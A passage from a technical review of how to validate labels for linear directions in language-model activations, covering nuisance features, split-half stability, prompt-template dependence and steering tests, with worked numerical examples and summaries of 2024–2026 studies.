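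A simplified model shows why decorrelation can leave some sensitivity behind. Suppose an activation contains a direction t when the target is present and a direction n when the nuisance is present, plus random noise:

h = T × t + N × n + noise

Let t and n each have length 1, and let c be the cosine similarity between them. If N is present in 90 per cent of the texts with the target and 10 per cent of those without it, the difference of means is

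v = t + (0.9 − 0.1) × n = t + 0.8n

Changing only N moves the score by v · n = c + 0.8, and changing only T moves it by v · t = 1 + 0.8c. If t and n are perpendicular, c is 0 and the nuisance sensitivity is 0.8. Decorrelated texts give v = t, so the sensitivity falls to c. It is then zero only if the model represents the two features along perpendicular directions. (The length of v does not matter here, because it cancels out when one shift is divided by the other.)

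Klein's simulation of this kind gave a sensitivity of about 0.75 when the features were correlated in the texts but their directions were perpendicular. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food were far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. A plain difference of means would therefore still be quite sensitive to food after the texts were balanced. Probes can do better because their direction can be fitted to avoid n.

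A researcher can also remove the nuisance direction before training. Klein estimated this direction from texts with the same target value, projected it out of the activations, and trained a probe on the result. For biographies in Qwen, this reduced the probe's sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no loss of AUROC. The method requires labels for the nuisance, so it works only for features the researcher has thought of.

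The two Amazon experiments show that researchers should check which features occur together in their own texts, not just in ordinary language. Negation is more common in negative reviews (64 per cent) than in positive ones (30 per cent), while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein imposed the same artificial correlation on each, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. For example, if someone collects warm replies from one shop and cold ones from another, the direction may encode the shop's name.

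Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. With decorrelated restaurant reviews, the median of the average shifts in Qwen was 0.07, but it was 0.25 when Klein ignored the sign of each review's shift. A direction like this could be unbiased on average and still mislead an engineer about a particular dialogue.

Klein lists several limits. Each test covers one named nuisance feature, so the direction may depend on others. Agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate, and no new human annotators checked the edits. Two other language models read a sample of accepted negation edits and rated 12 to 22 per cent of them as wrong, mostly because a change such as "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary" weakens the opinion. The experiments cover only two fairly small models and single linear scores. They examine what the score tracks in a text, but not whether the model uses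 it.

Some nuisances are hard to change on their own. In another experiment on toxic comments, Klein swapped the religious or sexual group mentioned in a comment for a different one. Both judges accepted only 13 per cent of the swaps in one direction and 29 per cent in the other. Replacing the group in a sentence about discrimination often also changes what the sentence claims.

### Separating a user's intent from nearby features

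Features of conversation are often less concrete than an opinion about food. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studies what users want when they share something they have made. Some want recognition, and others want evaluation, meaning to hear what is wrong with it.

Each message had two versions, one for each intent, that ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The words before this ending expressed pride in one version and asked for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon trained a probe on the activation just before the model began its reply, and tested it on phrasings that were not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was 100 per cent accurate at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts was 48 per cent accurate, about chance, so the probe was not simply matching words to intents.

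Only the messages asking for evaluation contained an instruction, so the probe might still have been detecting instructions. Kwon rewrote the messages asking for recognition to include one too, such as a request to celebrate without giving notes. The probe was still 89 to 100 per cent accurate across four models and three depths. The word counter's accuracy rose to 69 per cent, because the two kinds of request use different words. Neither design removes both differences, in instructions and in wording, but a probe that succeeds in both designs is unlikely to depend entirely on either difference.

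Warmth was another possible explanation. In one version, users did not state what they wanted, but the context suggested it. A birthday present for a parent implied recognition, and an item for a portfolio implied evaluation. A present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon therefore wrote messages for all four combinations of intent and warmth, trained the probe on the warm messages and tested it on the neutral ones. Accuracy was 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The directions for intent and warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.16. These results support separate directions more strongly in Qwen than in Llama, where much of what the probe learned did not transfer to neutral messages.

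The "intent" direction might only make the model offer more or less feedback, in which case "intent" is too broad a label. Qwen2.5-3B often offered feedback to users who wanted recognition, and steering along this direction raised the share of replies that offered no feedback from 65 to 98 per cent.

To test whether the intent direction can be told apart from a direction for offering feedback, Kwon computed the feedback direction by comparing the model's ordinary replies that offered feedback with those that did not, regardless of what the user wanted. Its cosine similarity with the intent direction was 0.09 to 0.13 in three models, while random directions gave 0.01 to 0.09. Kwon concludes that the two directions are separable but not unrelated, and notes that the feedback direction was a noisy estimate, which would tend to lower the similarity.

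Two directions can also give similar scores despite having a low cosine similarity. For example, suppose the first two numbers in every activation are equal. The directions (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) then give every text the same score, although their cosine similarity is 0. Researchers should also compute the correlation between the two directions' scores over a set of texts.

The behavioural evidence is less clear than the cosine similarity. Kwon applied the same steering to messages from users who had asked for criticism. The share of replies with feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent in another, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama. Kwon interprets this as the steered intent overriding the user's request. But a direction that represented "withhold feedback" would have the same effect, so the Qwen results do not favour either label.

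**Does steering change only the opening words?** Steering might make the model begin with "Congratulations", after which criticism would be out of place. To test this on 24 messages, Kwon counted the replies that offered feedback when the model was steered towards evaluation, then subtracted the number that did so when it was steered towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 14 with or without each reply's first sentence, so the effect did not depend on the opening. Leaving out the first sentence reduced the difference from 7 to 4 in Llama and from 4 to −2 in Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen2.5-3B result is inconclusive because the steered model went back to giving feedback as replies got longer.

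Kwon also tried steering along a direction that favours congratulatory openings over offers of feedback. This had almost no effect in Llama, which is evidence against the opening-words explanation. In the Qwen models it mostly produced incoherent text, so those results are little evidence either way. The absolute cosine similarity between the intent direction and the opening-words direction was at most 0.14.

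Some features cannot be separated from their vocabulary. Kwon tried a second contrast, between users who want to vent and users who want a solution, and the word counter reached 79 per cent. People can hardly ask to vent without using words about being heard. Removing those words would remove part of the feature, so any direction for venting will also respond to those words.

### When one direction mixes several features

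The difference of means in the simplified model was t + 0.8n because the two sets of texts differed in two ways. Real sets differ in many ways, and each difference adds a term. If warm replies contain more thanks, exclamation marks and first names than cold ones, the "warm" direction can include all three.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) splits steering directions into parts. One experiment compared PubMedQA, a set of questions and answers about biomedical research, with Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. The difference of means between the two sets might be labelled "biomedical", but it covers several subjects and styles.

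1. They paired each token's activation from PubMedQA with the most similar activation from a batch of Alpaca texts and subtracted one from the other. This produced many small steering directions instead of one average.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, using about four at a time.
3. They steered the model along each of the 16 directions, and GPT-5.4 compared the steered and unsteered replies to ten instructions and proposed a label.
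4. They tested the labels of the relevant directions on 128 other instructions, scoring each steered reply from 0 to 2 for how well it fitted. They kept directions that averaged more than 1 and that most of a panel of LLM judges considered distinct from the rest.

At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four parts remained. Their labels were cell signalling and gene regulation; medical treatment; research studies and findings; and diseases and complications.

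Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the parts were more consistent than the original direction by steering replies to another 128 instructions. A judge named the most prominent concept that steering had added to each reply, and the researchers measured how similar these names were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.205 for the original direction, which was a difference of means, and 0.329 for the four parts. The concepts added by the original direction ranged from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Across two models with two layers each, the original direction scored 0.143 to 0.205 on PubMedQA and the parts averaged 0.329 to 0.455.

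Some of this improvement came from the selection in step 4, which favours consistent directions whatever their origin. As a control, Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's 16 directions with 16 randomly chosen small differences from step 1 and filtered them in the same way. In Qwen at layer 20, the two that passed the filter averaged 0.187, below the original direction. In Llama at layer 23, the two that passed averaged 0.389, compared with 0.406 for the autoencoder's four. The autoencoder clearly helped in Qwen but made little difference to consistency in Llama.

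The split is not unique either. When Hiramatsu and colleagues trained the autoencoder from a different random start, six parts survived at layer 20 instead of four. The subjects were broadly similar, but one new part was labelled "Fabricated factual details". Singular value decomposition, a standard alternative, gave parts that were about as consistent but sometimes had different labels, including climate change in Llama. An LLM judge proposed the labels, tested them and named the concepts, with no human check. The method is useful for finding features that may be mixed into a direction, but each proposed part needs its own test on new dialogues.

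A single label sometimes also needs more than one direction. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42 per cent of the variance in its steering directions to real differences in how a concept appears in different contexts, which a single direction cannot represent. For example, warmth in a letter of condolence may differ from warmth in a birthday message. A direction built from birthday messages could then fail on condolences, even though "warm" describes both.

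### Choosing edits for a dialogue

Researchers can reduce these problems by matching the texts they use to build a direction. Heidari and colleagues matched their pairs of prompts for style, length and topic, but in Nemotron the order by averaged score still reversed between benchmarks. Researchers therefore still need to test the finished direction on edited texts.

It can also help to use examples that cover every combination of the labelled feature and the feature that occurs with it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for prompts that test a model and prompts from ordinary use, which usually differ in format. It includes both kinds of prompt in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and in a casual format. If a direction tracks testing, its scores should differ between test prompts and ordinary prompts within each format. If the scores depend on the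 format instead, the label is wrong.

Which features a direction should exclude depends on its label. Campbell and Fiske make a similar point about psychological tests, where a habit of agreeing with every statement is a source of error in one test and the trait of interest in another. A researcher who regards politeness as part of warmth does not need to separate the two. But the researcher should then include politeness in the label's description, because an engineer may otherwise expect a polite, distant reply to score low.

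The edits below would test the label "warm versus cold" for a help-desk agent's replies. Each edit needs blind judges to confirm that the warmth has not changed, and placebo edits that alter about as many words. Making each edit in both directions would also help, for example by lengthening some replies and shortening others.

| Nuisance feature | Edit that isolates it | What could spoil the edit |
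|---|---|---|
| Length | Add neutral facts, such as the order number and the dispatch date | Extra detail can seem attentive, and therefore warmer |
| Topic | Change a late parcel to a faulty printer throughout the dialogue | Some topics, such as illness, call for more sympathy |
| Politeness | Change "Could you please send the form?" to "Send the form" | Raters may also find the blunt version colder |
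| Sentiment | Change an approved refund to a refused one, keeping the agent's manner the same | Bad news may make the same friendly words seem insincere |
| Formatting | Turn a paragraph into a bulleted list with the same wording | A list can seem impersonal |
| Speaker | Move a sentence that either person could say from the agent's turn to the customer's | The sentence may be less natural, or mean something else, in the new position |

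## Does the direction stay the same when the prompts or the data change?

One team might reasonably build a "warm versus cold" direction from help-desk replies, and another from letters between friends. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, the label still describes the feature both teams had in mind, but it doesn't distinguish between the two directions. An engineer who uses one team's direction then can't assume that the other team's test results apply to it. Emotion directions can likewise depend on the stories used to build them.

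### Splitting one dataset in half

The simplest check is to split the texts randomly in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine similarity between the two directions. The average over many random splits is the split-half agreement.

Low agreement can simply mean that there are too few texts. Suppose each half has m texts with the feature and m without it, all independent. For a difference of means, the expected agreement is roughly

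cosine ≈ mS ÷ (1 + mS)

where S is the squared length of the true difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Take activations of 2,304 numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a true difference of length 10. Then S = 100 ÷ 4,608 = 0.022. With 48 warm and 48 cold texts, m is 24 and the agreement is only about 0.34. With ten times as many texts it rises to 0.84.

Even at 0.34, each half's direction would separate new warm texts from new cold ones by 5.9 standard deviations, so its AUROC would be almost exactly 1. Across all the texts, the two directions' scores would have a correlation of 0.93, but nearly all of that comes from the gap between the warm and cold groups. Among the warm texts alone, the correlation would be 0.34, so the two directions would rank those texts quite differently.

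Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* that sentiment can be read from activations even when its direction is unstable. They used pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used ten topics to choose the layer and train a probe, and the other fifteen to measure agreement and accuracy. When they split the data in half, they kept each topic's four pairs together. These are the ranges across four models, scored at the last token.

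| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 96.7 to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 76.7 to 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 62.5 to 74.2% |

The probes beat chance (50 per cent) in every case, including one where the agreement was 0.10. The probes' directions were less stable than the differences of means in all 23 comparisons, but Said and colleagues had chosen the layers to favour the difference of means. The researchers don't know why the languages differ. Each writer covered a separate block of topics, so some of the disagreement between topics may come from differences between writers.

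A stable direction can still have the wrong label. When Said and colleagues averaged one model's Yoruba activations over all tokens, the most stable layer had an agreement of 0.94, but its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length, so they excluded layers where this similarity was 0.15 or more.

Bootstrapping is a common alternative to split halves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) draws 32 training pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, and retrains a probe on them. It repeats this 200 times and calls a direction stable if the retrained probes' average cosine similarity with the original probe exceeds 0.8. This is a lenient test, because every resample comes from the texts used to find the original direction. A difference of means computed from pure noise would score about 0.71 with bootstrapping,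 but about 0 with split halves. In the simple model above, a bootstrap score of 0.8 corresponds to a split-half agreement of 0.28. These figures may differ for probes.

### Comparing two sources of text

Researchers can also compare directions built from texts by different writers or different language models. Noise in either direction lowers the cosine similarity, so they need to know how low it would be if noise were the only difference. Said and colleagues estimate this from the split-half agreements r₁ and r₂ of the two sources:

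expected cosine = √(g(r₁) × g(r₂)), with g(r) = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The function g corrects for each half containing only half of the texts. In AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the agreement was 0.329 for Yoruba texts by native writers and 0.487 for machine translations from English. The formula gives an expected cosine similarity of √(0.495 × 0.655) = 0.57, but the actual value was 0.16, so the two sources probably produce different directions. In the smallest Gemma model, native texts and human translations had an even lower similarity of 0.06, but noise alone could explain this because the expected value was only 0.08.

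The formula assumes that the two sources have independent errors. When Said and colleagues translated the native texts into English and back, the resulting direction was more similar to the original than expected in all 15 comparisons, presumably because both directions came from the same sentences.

### Changing the prompt template

Two halves of a dataset usually share a prompt template, so comparing them doesn't test whether another template would give the same direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël tested this with directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation, such as a trial watched by human supervisors, and six of ordinary use, such as a private chat. For each of the 36 pairs, the direction was the difference between the model's mean activations when the two descriptions were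 wrapped around the same task texts. The experiment covered ten models from four families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

Two directions built from the same pair of descriptions, using separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Using only the last token gave similar figures (0.98 and 0.35), which suggests that the gap did not arise just because the descriptions took up much of the text and dominated the average over tokens. With only one pair of descriptions and a split-half check, the direction would have seemed almost perfectly stable.

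According to Noël, 27 per cent of the variance was common to all 36 directions, 40 per cent was specific to the description of the evaluation, and 32 per cent was specific to the description of ordinary use. This implies that the average cosine similarity of 0.37 overstates the agreement between directions, because some pairs share one of their two descriptions. Two researchers who each wrote both descriptions from scratch would get directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.27.

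The choice of template also changed whether larger models scored higher. Earlier studies had measured how well such directions separate test prompts from real users' requests, with conflicting results on whether the score rises with model size. Noël repeated the measurement on four Qwen2.5 models. Across the 36 template combinations, the correlation between score and model size (on a logarithmic scale) ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. With the supervised trial as the evaluation, the correlation was 0.94 when ordinary use was an agent partway through a job and −0.82 when it was a private chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.78 between slopes from two separate halves of the scoring prompts.

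Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Scoring more prompts would hardly help, because the templates ranked the models differently. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need about nine templates if the real differences between models are as large as the published ones.

These variance figures depend on the set of templates, and a narrower set would have looked more stable. They also come from a single model family. The models' share was 3 per cent in a second family and 13 per cent in a third. The study doesn't test whether models represent being evaluated. The templates also differ in meaning. A safety test and a leaderboard are different situations, so some of the directions may be accurate for narrower labels than "evaluation".

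### When cosine similarity and order disagree

Stability can also mean that two directions put the same dialogues in the same order. This need not match the cosine similarity, which ignores how much activations vary. If the numbers in an activation are uncorrelated, the covariance between two directions' scores is

covariance = sum of u_j × v_j × (variance of number j)

where u and v are the directions. The cosine similarity is the same sum without the variances. Suppose the first number in each activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1.

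| Directions | Cosine similarity | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.97 |
| (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.84 | −0.79 |

The directions in the top row are quite different but rank dialogues almost identically, because both scores depend mostly on the first number. The directions in the bottom row are similar, but they rank dialogues in nearly opposite orders because their small difference is in the number that varies most.

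Real activations are at least this uneven. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied by more than a small threshold. They found only 57 to 63 such directions in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 dimensions. The true number is probably higher, because 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions.

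Someone monitoring conversations should care more about whether two directions rank dialogues in the same order, and should check this separately among warm dialogues and among cold ones. Cosine similarity matters more for steering, which adds the direction itself to the model's activations. Different models' activations have different coordinates, so researchers can compare only the rankings between models, as they might for persona components.

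### Disagreement among individual pairs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that steering worked much better for some datasets than for others, and that it often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of two-answer questions about a model's behaviour to study why steering is unreliable. They computed directions for Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 questions per dataset, then tested the directions on 500 others by measuring how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the intended answer. They also compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples.

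Braun and colleagues compared directions from different prompt types and found cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because when they redrew 200 or more examples of one type, the resulting directions had similarities above 0.99. Some of the difference comes from the choice of token, since they recorded the activation at the answer if the prompt included one and at the end of the prompt otherwise. But even among prompts that included an answer, the similarity fell as low as 0.25.

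Every prompt type steered the model the right way on average, and none was clearly best. But steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

The best predictor of how well a dataset would steer was how closely its individual pairs agreed. Each question gives a difference vector, which is the activation with the intended answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering direction is the average of these vectors. Suppose one dataset has the difference vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), and another has (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8). All four vectors have length 5, and both averages point along the first axis. But the cosine similarity between each vector and its dataset's average is 0.8 in the first dataset and 0.28 in the second, so the second average describes neither of its pairs well.

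Braun (2025) reports in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that datasets whose difference vectors agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the datasets that steered best, a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the average vector, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5. In the worst, it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to a cosine similarity below about 0.25. Steering moved about half of the questions the wrong way in the six worst datasets, compared with 9.5 to 22.5 per cent in the six best.

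Adding more data does not make conflicting difference vectors agree. Braun found that, for most datasets, 150 pairs were enough to give a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from all 500 pairs, which included those 150. The average of conflicting vectors becomes stable as the sample grows, even if it represents few of them. Researchers should therefore report agreement among the difference vectors as well as split-half agreement.

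*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of steering success was a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio is essentially the S in the split-half formula. Its correlation with steering success across datasets and layers was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement among the difference vectors predicted success almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

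To find out why, the study generated artificial activations from a known direction mixed with other features. The difference of means tended to match the known direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that steering fails when the computed direction differs from the real one. But the artificial data had a single true direction by design, which a real feature may not have.

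### Can different directions be equivalent?

Some researchers think the differences between directions matter less than they seem to. The directions may share a part that represents the feature, with each template adding something of its own. Noël's results are consistent with this, because 27 per cent of the variance was common to all the directions. Averaging over templates would strengthen the shared part. By the same figures, if two teams each averaged the directions from 36 combinations of six new descriptions of each kind, their averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with 0.27 for single combinations.

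Another possibility is that different directions have the same effect on the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that a small steering step v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the later layers. If another vector n has no effect (Jn = 0), then v and v + n steer identically. They compared differences of means with first principal components for five traits in two models. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts differed little when measured with classifiers (Cohen's d below 0.27).

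That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two directions that barely change a trait would also produce similar texts. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured changes in the model's scores for the next token. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed these scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. They take this as confirmation of equivalence, but the replacement moves the activation about 1.41 times as far, so distance alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. For formality in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores almost as much as steering itself did (40.9 compared with 43.7).

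*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar case. A direction built from one question set didn't align with the directions from any of the other sets, but it still steered the model on one of those sets. However, this direction came from a much earlier layer, where the same feature could well have a different direction.

Braun's thesis tests more strictly whether directions from different prompt types are equivalent. The directions tended to work on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The correlations were much lower across individual questions, and some were negative. The directions therefore had similar average effects but were not interchangeable.

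Two directions can steer a model identically and still give different results when used for monitoring. Suppose only the first number in an activation affects the output. Steering with (1, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 5). But for two replies with activations (2, 3) and (3, 1), the dot products are 2 and 3 with the first direction and 17 and 8 with the second, which ranks the replies in the opposite order.

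The following results would help to separate these explanations when two datasets for "warmth" give different directions.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Too few texts | Split-half agreement is low, and the two directions converge as both datasets grow |
| A shared part | An average over several templates orders dialogues from an unused template by warmth, and what remains of each direction after removing the average does not |
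| The same steering effect | Both directions change the same individual replies by similar amounts, and much more than matched random directions do |
| True instability | Each direction has high split-half agreement, but they order the same dialogues differently and averaging over templates does not help |

If the instability is real, each direction needs a narrower label, such as "warm, as in help-desk replies".

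## Does steering along the direction confirm its label?

A "warm" direction can track warmth without affecting what the model writes, much as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature without heating it. In a steering test, the researcher keeps the prompt the same, adds the direction to the model's activations, and checks whether the replies become warmer. Only the activations differ, so any systematic change in the replies must come from the added direction.

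Steering provides a kind of evidence that we can't get by reading scores from text. But successful steering may have changed politeness or length as much as warmth, and the model may not use the direction when nobody is steering it, as in the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described.

### Several strengths, in both directions

A test that only adds the direction can be misleading about which way it steers. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed differences of means from the outputs of single attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these directions were very good at separating texts with a concept from texts without it, but adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more. One was for myopia, a preference for short-term rewards. A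 researcher who only added this direction would have seen no increase in myopia and might have dropped the label, even though the direction detected myopia well and subtracting it made the model more myopic.

Torop and colleagues could often detect these inverted directions without generating any text, because adding one lowered the scores for the same concept in later attention heads. When they used this check to correct the signs in an established steering method, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent.

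The strength of a push should also be expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length, so that it can be compared between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation length of about 35 at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and about 1,577 at one layer of Qwen3 1.7B. A push of length 10 is therefore large in the Llama model and negligible in the Qwen model.

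As with layers, reporting only the best of many strengths inflates the result. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure its effect. That works well for comparing methods, but reporting the results at every strength is more informative for checking a label, because it shows the strength at which the label stops fitting.

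### Random and perpendicular directions

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction changes what it writes, so researchers usually compare the tested direction's effect with that of random directions applied at the same strength and layer. By the formula given earlier for comparing labels, reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 random directions, since (1 + 0) ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.05.

Steering along random directions also damages the output. At the strength Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used for their comparison, it cut the variety of words by about a third, so they compared the kind of damage rather than whether there was any. They took three nearly perpendicular sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3 1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three at once sometimes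 produced grammatical sentences filled with placeholder text. A strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 replies under 50 random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. The size of the distortion therefore can't explain the placeholders.

A random direction can also be too easy to beat. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, its cosine similarity with the tested direction is typically only about 0.02 in size, and it may point where real activations hardly vary. A stricter control is a direction with a known, different meaning. If u is the "warm" direction and p is a "polite" one, both of length one, the part of p that is perpendicular to u is

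p' = p − (p · u)u

The researcher rescales p' to length one and steers with it at the same strengths as u. If p' makes replies as warm as u does, the label "warm" does not distinguish u from p'.

Wu, Zhao and Chen combined these controls in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). A direction for Paris passed only if it raised the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo did the reverse, and random directions did neither.

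### Blind ratings and a check on fluency

As with sorted dialogues, raters should not know which direction or strength produced a reply. They should also rate features other than the labelled one, separately if possible. Suppose they rate warmth and politeness from 0 to 10, and the steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length.

| Strength | Warmth | Politeness | Fluent replies | Warmth, random directions |
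|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 92% | 4.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 98% | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 99% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 97% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 61% | 4.2 |

Between −0.2 and 0.2, warmth rises by 2.2 points and politeness by 0.3. Steering along random directions over the same range raises warmth by 0.1. These results would support "warm versus cold" as a steering label from −0.4 to 0.2. At 0.4, two in five replies are no longer fluent, so the lower warmth rating there is little evidence for or against the label.

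Standard fluency checks can miss serious damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that detectors for repeated loops and abnormal length found no failures in some sets of steered replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Checking how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model was no better. This check would favour repetitive text over a successful change, because text whose style had really changed tended to score as less probable. They added a measure of word variety that compares each reply with unsteered replies to the same prompt, which showed that several apparent effects were breakdowns in the text. It is still worth reading a random sample of replies, particularly at the steering strengths where the labelled feature seems to change most.

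### Does a stronger push mean more of the feature?

In a common version of the linear representation hypothesis, the length of a feature's vector represents the feature's intensity. The strength column in the table would then measure the degree of warmth, and doubling the strength should roughly double the warmth, at least until the text breaks down.

Hewitt constructed a counterexample using gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to improve a result. He found a single direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Each strength worked only for its own task. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Increasing the strength from there produced a different behaviour instead of more negative text, so strength did not correspond to the degree of negativity.

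An ordinary network can do this because its layers contain bends, such as the function max(0, x), which is 0 for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Suppose a direction pushes with strength s, and later layers compute one number for each of two tasks:

A = max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1)

B = max(0, s − 1) − 2 × max(0, s − 2)

At steering strength s = 1, A is 1 and B is 0; at s = 2, A is 0 and B is 1. If the model performs the task with the larger number, the direction steers it towards A at s = 1 and towards B at s = 2. A researcher who tested only s = 1 would name the direction after A.

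Hewitt also found two directions that each steered well for a different task, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. So adding a "warm" direction to a "formal" one may not produce warm, formal replies, even if both labels are right.

One objection is that such vectors would not be expected to be natural, because gradient descent searched for a direction with four effects, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's own activations on real text. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call averages or sparse autoencoder features more natural, since an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is odd too. Optimised vectors also steer better, with fewer side effects. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

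His experiments show that such directions exist, but not how often a researcher would find one by accident. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a milder case, in which nobody had optimised the direction for steering. They used the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after phrases in which a model points out that it is only an AI. On questions about the model's identity, 87.5 per cent of unsteered replies contained a disclaimer. At a steering strength of +1,000, none did. At +500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, but only a minority of replies at that strength were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at −200 along a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and those replies passed every coherence check.

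They then screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features under a plan fixed in advance and found no further coherent switch. The output had already degenerated at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen can't show how common such switches are. A steering label is safest when it includes the range of strengths it applies to, such as "warmer at strengths up to 0.2".

### Does the direction contain the named feature?

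In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Shukla tested whether a direction that steers text toward a concept, such as French, also contains the model's feature for that concept. The tests covered 950 concepts from *AXBENCH* and a collection about computer security, and used four ways of building steering vectors at five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Shukla's protocol, Structural Specificity Testing, breaks a steering vector into sparse autoencoder features and checks whether they include the feature for the intended concept more often than calibrated baselines do. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, or about four in 950. If the autoencoder had 16,384 features, a common size for this model, picking 20 at random would find the right one for about one concept in 950. After correction for the 20 combinations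 of method and layer, none of the recovery rates was significantly above chance.

Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's text the most, but they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed by a formula seemed to match some features, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons why inspecting a steering vector this way, by passing it through a sparse autoencoder, produces misleading results. The paper mainly studies a direction for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, in the same Gemma model.

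**Steering vectors differ from ordinary activations.** An autoencoder computes each feature's activation by taking a dot product with the input and adding a bias, a constant learned from ordinary activations. A steering vector is much shorter than those activations, so the bias dominates. When Mayne and colleagues decomposed a vector of zeros, the most active feature had an activation of 89.06. The same feature was also the most active for the corrigibility vector, at 95.04, and four of the top five features were the same for both. Lengthening the steering vector didn't solve the problem. The biases offset a large component that all ordinary activations share, but a steering vector lacks that component because it is made by subtracting one average from another, which removes it.

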